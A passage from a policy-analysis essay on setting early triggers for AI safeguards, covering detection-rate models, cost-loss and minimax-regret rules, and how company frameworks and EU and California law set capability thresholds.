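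Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place all tests on a single scale of danger, y. A model with true level yₜ fails every test above that level, while tests at or below it detect the ability at a rate r(y). The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. The probability that this estimate is no higher than y is

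F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y to yₜ.

If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance that the tests have not yet revealed a crossing is e^(−kx) when the model is x steps past the threshold. The estimate eventually lags the true value by 1/k steps on average, so doubling the detection rate halves the average lag.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with danger rising by one step per period and a threshold usually set at 5. They compare thorough testing with testing at a quarter of the detection rate. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results.

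| Tests | Thorough testing | Thin testing |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good at every level | Lag of 0.5 steps, crossing almost never missed | Lag of 1.5 steps, missed just under 10% of the time |
| Nearly absent from one step above the threshold | Lag of just under 0.5 steps, missed about 10% of the time | Lag of 1.27 steps, missed 40% of the time |
| Nearly absent before the threshold is reached | Lag of about 1 step, missed over 80% of the time | Lag of about 1 step, missed over 80% of the time |

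The lags count only crossings that the tests eventually detect, so thin testing seems to get faster in the second row even though it misses four times as many crossings. In the last row, good tests at lower levels no longer help. METR's and AISI's test suites have a similar weakness, since both have many short tasks and few long ones.

These lags belong in the safety margin. If one step is one doubling of the time horizon and the factor of 2 does not already cover missed abilities, a lag of 0.5 steps lowers the 17-hour trigger to 12 hours, and a lag of 1.5 steps lowers it to 6 hours.

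Concentrating all tests at the threshold would not solve the problem, because evaluators would see no upward trend before capabilities cross it. They would have neither the current level nor the doubling time that the formula needs. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe abilities.

They also simulate competition leading developers to cut spending on new tests. The existing tests work well for a while, so the estimates look reliable. Then models become too capable for the tests to measure, and the shortfall widens quickly just past the threshold. Starting late on tests makes this worse, because evaluators must do more work in less time, with fewer past measurements for judging which level of danger to prepare for.

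The numbers in the model are illustrative. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never give false positives and that all danger can be measured on one scale. They looked at evaluations by METR and Apollo Research but could not infer detection rates from them. The model can show which gaps in testing are most dangerous, but nobody can yet use it to calculate how late a real warning would be.

### Early triggers and false alarms

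A large allowance for error can make a trigger fire immediately. If the true horizon might be ten times the measured one, the 17-hour trigger drops to 3.4 hours, which models had already passed by January 2026. A critic could fairly say that such a trigger is just a demand to act now, since no new measurement could change the decision.

Acting immediately is sometimes right when being late would be far worse than being early, but it need not mean taking every precaution. Each precaution has its own cost, and therefore its own trigger. A precaution that costs a thousandth of L is worth taking once the probability reaches 0.1%, while one that costs a third of L is worth taking only once it reaches 33%. Wide forecast error therefore justifies planning and testing long before it justifies halting development.

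False alarms are a more serious problem, because the rule produces many of them by design. If a developer with a ratio of 1/20 starts at exactly 5%, 19 of every 20 starts will have been earlier than necessary. The combined cost of the 20 starts equals the single loss they prevent.

People may also stop listening. If each false alarm does further damage D to trust, starting costs C plus D whenever the crossing does not come in time, and the rule becomes

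p > (C + D) / (L + D).

If L is 20C and D is C, the developer should start at 9.5% instead of 5%. Lost trust is therefore a reason to set a somewhat higher trigger, and a much higher one only if D is many times C. Bova and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, in which people under deadline pressure dismiss a real warning as a false positive and then look for justifications. They suggest stating before a test which results would show that current estimates are too low.

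### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject using such probabilities in public decisions. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by citing similar past events, deducing it from a reliable theory or having a good record of past forecasts. Human extinction from AI has no close precedent and no such theory, and nobody can have a record of predicting it.

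Even a forecaster with a long record on other questions could greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still look as skilled as one who does not. If one forecaster always reported the true probability and another did the same but never went below 1%, telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

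In practice the estimates differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when governments restrict people's freedom, they owe the public an explanation, which a guess does not provide.

Their argument is about extinction, and they accept forecasts of milestones such as capability test scores, because forecasters can build up a record on those. If the threshold is a test score, the probability p in the cost-loss rule is a forecast of this kind. Their objection applies fully to L, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is once a model has the capability. But if estimates of L differ by a factor of 100, the trigger in the earlier table moves only from 24 hours to 10. A disagreement that large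 matters much more for deciding whether to ban a technology than for deciding when to start preparing safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development. One reader replied that the risk could also be high, so policies should help in that case too. Better tests and security are easy to justify by that standard, but a long halt and a refusal ever to slow down both fail it.

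### Estimating the loss

Officials can use the rule without knowing L exactly. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) suggests varying the ratio of L to C and reporting the range over which acting is better. If there is a 10% chance of a crossing before safeguards are ready, starting is better whenever L is more than ten times C. Officials then need only judge whether being caught unprepared would be more than ten times as bad as having safeguards a few months early.

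In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) recommends a similar break-even analysis when analysts can set limits on a regulation's benefits but can't assign probabilities to them. A regulation that costs $100 million is worth adopting if its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion. This analysis fails when the benefits could range from nothing to preventing human extinction and the costs are just as uncertain.

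*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes narrowing that range with a method from terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the time, place, wind and amount of material. For AI, one group would write equally detailed scenarios, and an independent group of underwriters would estimate their probabilities and losses. The detail makes losses easier to estimate and exposes implausible stories. But the method leaves out any catastrophe that nobody has imagined, so its total is likely to be too low.

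### Can precaution forbid everything?

*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that strong forms of the precautionary principle give no guidance because they forbid both regulating and not regulating. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) likewise says that the principle "leads in no directions at all". Strong forms require regulation whenever an activity might cause harm, even if the evidence is speculative, but regulation might cause harm too. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs but deprives others of drugs that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

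The same conflict arises with AI. Holding back a model that is good at hacking may deny it to defenders who would use it to repair their software. The cost-loss rule avoids paralysis because it counts such harms in C and compares them with L. It can recommend waiting, which the strong principle never can. Sunstein does not object to weaker forms of precaution, which only allow action before the evidence is conclusive. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that his own Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify regulating AI.

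When probabilities are unavailable, some writers defend a stricter rule called maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, supports using it for AI. Sunstein objects that eliminating the worst case may be very expensive, sacrifice enormous benefits or create new risks that are just as uncertain.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, limits maximin to cases where the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable, the threat is realistic, and people care little about what they would give up. Giving up advanced AI altogether fails the last condition for anyone who expects large benefits from it. Putting safeguards in place a few months early comes much closer to meeting it, so maximin is easier to defend for an early trigger than for a ban.

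### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is a less pessimistic rule than maximin. Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 because maximin considers only worst cases. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, define the regret of an action as the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The decision-maker chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

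In the choice between starting and waiting, starting has a regret of C if no crossing comes, and waiting has a regret of L − C if one does. Under minimax regret, the developer should therefore start whenever L is more than twice C, whatever the forecast. If forecasters can put p between a and b, the developer should start when the midpoint, (a + b)/2, exceeds C/L. With a range of 1% to 15% and C/L of 5%, the midpoint is 8%, so the developer should start.

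The rule can also be used to choose between triggers. The table shows when safeguards would be ready, relative to the ideal date, under the 17-hour and 33-hour triggers. It covers doubling times of four and seven months, each with a measured horizon that is either exact or half the true one.

| True situation | 17-hour trigger | 33-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, exact | 4 months early | On time |
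| 4 months, half the true horizon | On time | 4 months late |
| 7 months, exact | 14 months early | 7 months early |
| 7 months, half the true horizon | 7 months early | On time |

In the worst case, the lower trigger starts safeguards 14 months early. The higher trigger's worst case is starting them four months late, provided that a month without needed safeguards is at least about twice as bad as a month of unnecessary ones. If it is more than about 3.6 times as bad, the lower trigger has the smaller maximum regret, regardless of how likely each outcome is.

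The best trigger depends on which situations the decision-maker includes. If the doubling time could be two months, even the 17-hour trigger would leave 2.5 to 4.5 months without safeguards, and a lower trigger might be best. Dominitz and Manski warn against both assuming too much and including unrealistic possibilities. In climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied minimax regret across 100 versions of the uncertain facts and found that this criterion supported faster emissions cuts.

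Minimax regret does better than a forecast-based trigger when the forecast is far too low. If forecasters say 1% and the true probability is 10%, the cost-loss rule with a threshold of 1/20 leads to waiting, which loses 2C on average, while minimax regret leads to starting the precaution, which loses only C. If the 1% is right, waiting loses 0.2C on average, so minimax regret wastes 0.8C. Minimax regret is therefore a poor choice when forecasters have a good record on the question.

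### Cheap steps and speed limits

A developer can often postpone the expensive final step by doing part of the preparation early. If designing and testing safeguards in advance cuts that step from six months to one, the lead time falls from nine months to four. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger then rises from 17 hours to 40, which delays the final step by five months. Similarly, one developer's plan, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, requires the company to run dedicated tests for dangerous capabilities if a model scores high on ordinary benchmarks.

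A rough forecast is enough to justify a cheap step. If p is somewhere between 1% and 10%, forecasters cannot tell whether a step with a ratio of 1/20 is worthwhile, but a step with a ratio of 1/1,000 clearly is. Taking cheap steps first works better than using a single trigger when forecasts are vague and the developer can reverse the early steps. It does not help if most of the money must be spent before the long part of the work, such as moving to more secure computers, can begin.

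Some decisions, such as releasing a model that anyone can download, are hard to reverse. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator facing a company that knows more about a technology than society does and has more to gain or less to lose from it. The paper proves that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how much the technology may grow in each period, and the regulator tightens or loosens it as it learns. A company that goes slower than the cap keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives, which also benefits society. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar result for adaptive quotas.

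A speed limit does better than a trigger when companies hide what they know or when safeguards cannot keep up with rapid progress. Setting the limit still requires probabilities, because the regulator in the model bases it on an initial belief about how likely the technology is to be harmful. The model has only one company, so it leaves out the risk that a foreign rival ignores the limit.

Gan examines a stronger version, in which a company first puts all its computation into safety research and then resumes development at the original pace. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet its limits on both risk and delay, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Both risk figures come from assumed inputs, so they illustrate the trade-off and are not forecasts.

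### More frequent tests and better data

Testing monthly instead of quarterly shortens the lead time from nine months to seven. At a four-month doubling time, this raises the trigger from 17 hours to 24. Reducing the measurement error from a factor of 2 to 1.4 has the same effect, since each change saves half a doubling. Frequent tests are most valuable when the pace might change suddenly, because each result replaces part of the forecast with a measurement. They help little if building safeguards takes most of the lead time.

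More frequent tests can produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reaching the trigger and the errors are independent, four tests a year have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and twelve have a 46% chance. Checking a surprising result on new tasks before taking an expensive step would reduce this risk.

The value of better data depends on how often the data would change the decision. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) measures a warning's value against the cheaper of two policies that ignore it, always acting and never acting. Suppose the loss from a crossing without precautions, L, is 20 times the cost of starting them early, C. The chance of a crossing is 5%, and a new test would warn of 80% of crossings and raise a false alarm in 10% of cases where no crossing follows. Following the test would cost 0.34C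 on average, compared with C for either fixed policy. If C is $10 million, the test is worth up to about $6.7 million.

If the chance of a crossing is 20%, the same test has no value. Following it would cost 1.04C, slightly more than always starting, because the test misses one crossing in five and each miss causes a large loss. Better data are most valuable when p is close to C/L. When p is far above C/L, the developer should start without waiting for another result.

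Collecting more data of the same kind also cannot answer every question. Dominitz and Manski distinguish errors that shrink as a sample grows from gaps in knowledge that remain at any sample size. For example, adding more software tasks cannot show where the danger threshold lies, so money for finding it is better spent on experiments with attackers, defenders and novices.

If a capability doubles every four months, a six-month study to reduce measurement error uses up one and a half doublings of the safety margin. Even if the study eliminated a twofold error, it would recover only one doubling. A developer close to its trigger should therefore build safeguards while the study is under way.

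## Triggers in company policies and in law

Very few of the rules that companies and governments use to decide when precautions begin include a numerical safety margin. Most rules depend on test results or the amount of computation used in training, and a few depend on a forecast. Most are voluntary, though Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices law.

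### A buffer that nobody could measure

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, came closest to a formula. The company promised to retest its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training run. It also promised a buffer, so that the tests would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous capability.

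If effective compute doubles every 3.2 months, as estimated earlier, it grows sixfold in about eight months. Three of those months could pass before the next test, leaving about five to allow for errors in the tests and finish the safeguards.

To know that a test will give a warning when effective compute is still a sixth of the dangerous level, evaluators have to predict how scores will change as compute grows, and scores on narrow tasks often jump or stall. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it did not design its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

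The same review found that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The delay hardly matters, but leaving out techniques is more serious because it makes a model look weaker than it is, which uses up part of the buffer unnoticed.

Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Staff instead had to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold and informally estimate how further scaling would change its results. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because teams had been prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones. With the old buffer, a six-month interval would have left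 only about two months for errors and safeguards. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the phrase "sufficiently far away" without specifying a distance.

### A threshold that a forecast can meet

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This was partly because there were too few hard tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a 2026 forum post, describes how developers could once cite particular scores as evidence that a model was below a threshold, until models began to score near the maximum on these tests.

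Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The July 2026 version contains no multiple of effective compute and no buffer. Anthropic promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it determines that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, regardless of when staff began using the model.

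Models can meet the current threshold for automated research in either of two ways. One is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
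- Automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in that time. This is a much higher standard than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

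Anthropic has refined this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the doubling refers to the pace of AI progress, not to productivity. In July it addressed the case where AI doubles the pace of research but a shortage of computation halves it. Anthropic does not count the threshold as met in that case, because progress is no faster than before, even though AI has had a large effect. Anthropic wants to identify the start of rapid self-improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The changes made the definition clearer, but a forecaster who had predicted a crossing date in February might have to redo the forecast in July.

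### The November declaration

The words "or expect" mattered on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with two earlier versions. In October, Anthropic had warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

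This threshold gave little of the advance warning that forecast-based thresholds are supposed to give. METR had already estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

A trigger that allowed for measurement error would have given an earlier warning. If the upper half of METR's interval for the speed-up, from 1.9 to 2.8, follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a developer willing to accept a 5% chance that the true speed-up has already passed twofold should act when the measured speed-up reaches about 1.4. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report. If the two figures measure the same thing, a trigger of 1.4 would have been reached by late September. A developer that also needed time to prepare safeguards would have to set the trigger even lower.

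The declaration is also hard to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic also stopped METR from publishing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

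METR had already criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February report and finds that it did not adequately support the claim METR had agreed to assess, that the risk was very low. METR thought that the public version of the August report understated the private evidence, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

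Anthropic's obligations now are less clear. On meeting the threshold, it plans to carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment systematically and get outside reviews of its risk reports. None of these steps requires it to slow down. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with similar models have strong safety measures. Both promises cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the threshold for automated research. The day before the declaration, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. Anthropic may therefore have met the threshold without having a model that these promises cover.

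### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also began with fixed multiples of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for tests after every twofold increase. At the earlier estimate of growth, a sixfold increase takes about eight months and a twofold increase about three. Both companies later replaced these multiples with more flexible wording. The details below come from Google DeepMind's 2025 framework and OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and both companies revise these documents from time to time.

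Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold on its early-warning tests, below the capability level it considers dangerous. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. The gap between the two levels is similar to the safety margin described in the previous section, because it allows for growth between tests. Google DeepMind can also test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up. But it does not publish a general formula for the size of the gap, and it promises regular tests without fixing an interval.

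The alert system has worked at least once. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the dangerous level. Google DeepMind responded by planning to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. Outsiders could not tell how much extra time the alert had given the company to prepare.

Under OpenAI's first framework, some precautions applied when a model reached a risk level or when OpenAI forecast that it would. The 2025 version relies more on test results. OpenAI sets indicative scores on automated tests, investigates further where needed, and has a group of senior staff weigh the evidence. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The 2025 version sets no fixed testing interval or numerical margin, and it places no general duty on OpenAI to publish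 forecast dates.

OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement capability in two ways. One is an AI agent that outperforms the best human research scientists. The other is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second a lagging indicator, and the delay could be large, because three months at that pace would contain 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI's definition requires a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's policy a twofold one, so the two companies could respond very differently to the same trend.

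### A duty to forecast in the European code

The clearest duty to forecast is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

Signatories that define risk tiers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A company could therefore meet this requirement with the kind of forecast described earlier, including one that averages over several curve shapes.

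The code also requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Companies should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been, which amounts to using past errors to set the margin.

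A developer could forecast a capability accurately and still be unprepared if its safeguards are not working when the capability arrives. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters it uses against chemical and biological misuse.

The code requires an appropriate margin but does not specify its size, and it does not link the forecast to a starting date for safeguards. A company could estimate a 30% chance of reaching a new tier within six months, need nine months to prepare, and still satisfy the forecasting requirement. Any obligation to prepare sooner would have to come from the more general duty to keep risks acceptable. Companies submit their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but may publish only summaries, so outsiders may be unable to score the forecasts later.

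### Computation as a legal limit

Some laws use training computation to decide which models they cover. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

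Before training begins, developers know roughly how much computation they will use, so a trigger based on computation can apply months before anyone can test the model. Developers also cannot lower the figure by testing poorly. But computation is only a rough guide to capability, and the relation between the two changes as algorithms improve.

If better algorithms let a developer build a leading model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, that model falls below California's threshold. The law may still cover the developer because of a larger model, but duties that apply to each frontier model would not apply to the smaller one.

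A US executive order introduced the limit of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, and the government revoked the order in January 2025. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since October 2023, a capability that would have required 10²⁶ operations then would require about 3 × 10²⁴ in December 2026. If they have become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it would require about 4 × 10²³. Both figures are also below the EU's limit. They are rough, because efficiency gains differ between abilities and between small and large models.

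Lawmakers would have to halve the limit about every eight months to keep covering the same level of capability if annual gains are threefold, or about every five months if they are sixfold. After two years, the two limits would differ by a factor of four. A falling limit would also eventually cover many small developers whose models are no longer near the frontier.

Training computation also excludes the computation spent when people use a model, which greatly affected success in AISI's hacking tests. Two users can therefore get very different capabilities from the same model, and no limit on training can account for the difference.

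Outsiders cannot easily check who has crossed a training computation threshold, because developers of closed models rarely disclose how much computation they used. Regulators therefore need figures from the developers. Computation is better suited to deciding which developers must report and test their models than to deciding when a particular safeguard becomes necessary. A threshold used only as a first filter can be set low, because an unnecessary test does much less harm than failing to test a dangerous model.

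The EU has a partial remedy for models that fall below its limit. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, and can change the limit. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but changing them requires a new law.

### The rules compared

The previous section's formula places a trigger below the threshold, with a margin that combines an allowance for error and a lead time. A rule should also state what happens if the forecast is wrong. The table compares each rule with these two requirements. The entry for Anthropic's 2026 policy covers the threshold for automated research.

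| Rule | Depends on | Margin | Error allowance | Lead time | If the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Test results | Sixfold effective compute | Included in margin | Included in margin | No training or release without adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Observed or expected progress | None | None | None | No specific rule |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Test results | Alert threshold, no general size | Not stated | Time until next test | Test more often or move the alert threshold |
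| OpenAI, April 2025 | Test results and judgement | None | Further testing, no size | None | Safeguards required once the level is reached |
| EU code, 2025 | Test results, with forecast dates | Required, no size | Required, no size | No starting date for safeguards | Update the framework |
| EU AI Act | Computation used or expected | None | Commission can designate other models | Notice within two weeks | Commission can change the limit |
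| California SB 53 | Computation used or planned | None | None | None | Yearly advice on definitions |

The only numerical margin is in a policy that Anthropic has replaced. The EU code covers more parts of the standard than any other document here, but it lets companies choose every number. The two laws set precise limits, but neither limit measures danger, so an error allowance would be of little use without evidence about how capability depends on computation.

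None of the rules gives a probability at which a company must act. A company can therefore publish an honest forecast and still choose, after seeing it, whether a 5% or a 50% chance is enough to begin work on safeguards.

### Why companies want flexible wording

Anthropic gives several reasons for avoiding fixed rules. Tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or trigger precautions well before they are needed. Its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It has also found lists of required safeguards too rigid and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

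Test saturation supports the first two reasons, because a trigger defined as a score on a 2024 test might have gone off long ago or become impossible to interpret. But saturation is a reason to replace the test on a published schedule, and it doesn't explain why a policy should have no margin at all.

Another reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. Competition is a reason to make some expensive precautions depend on what competitors do, but it is a weaker reason for vague measurement, since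 a company could publish a precise forecast without promising to stop development.

California's law may give companies another reason to be vague. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, so a company that commits to an exact number could face penalties for missing it slightly. Anthropic reduces this problem for its own policy by keeping separate documents for legal requirements.

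Critics think that flexibility has gone too far. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* accepts Anthropic's decision to release that model but argues that the process for such decisions "is breaking down" and may not give the right answer for stronger models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses the company's changed thresholds under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". Staff who follow a rule's purpose instead of its wording can respond to dangers the wording misses, but they can also persuade themselves that an inconvenient result does not count.

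A rule such as "sufficiently far away" lets a company decide what counts as far after it has seen the scores. Standard risk management tries to prevent this by fixing the criteria first. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a process in which an organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the risk and compares it with them. They find that safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established frameworks or may undermine them.

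Even a wrong number can be useful, because people can check it. Anthropic had specified a factor of six, so its staff could discover that their tests did not establish it, and the company reported the failure. A developer could keep that advantage by publishing a rough margin with its uncertainty and a date for revising it. If the margin later proved too small, outsiders could see by how much.
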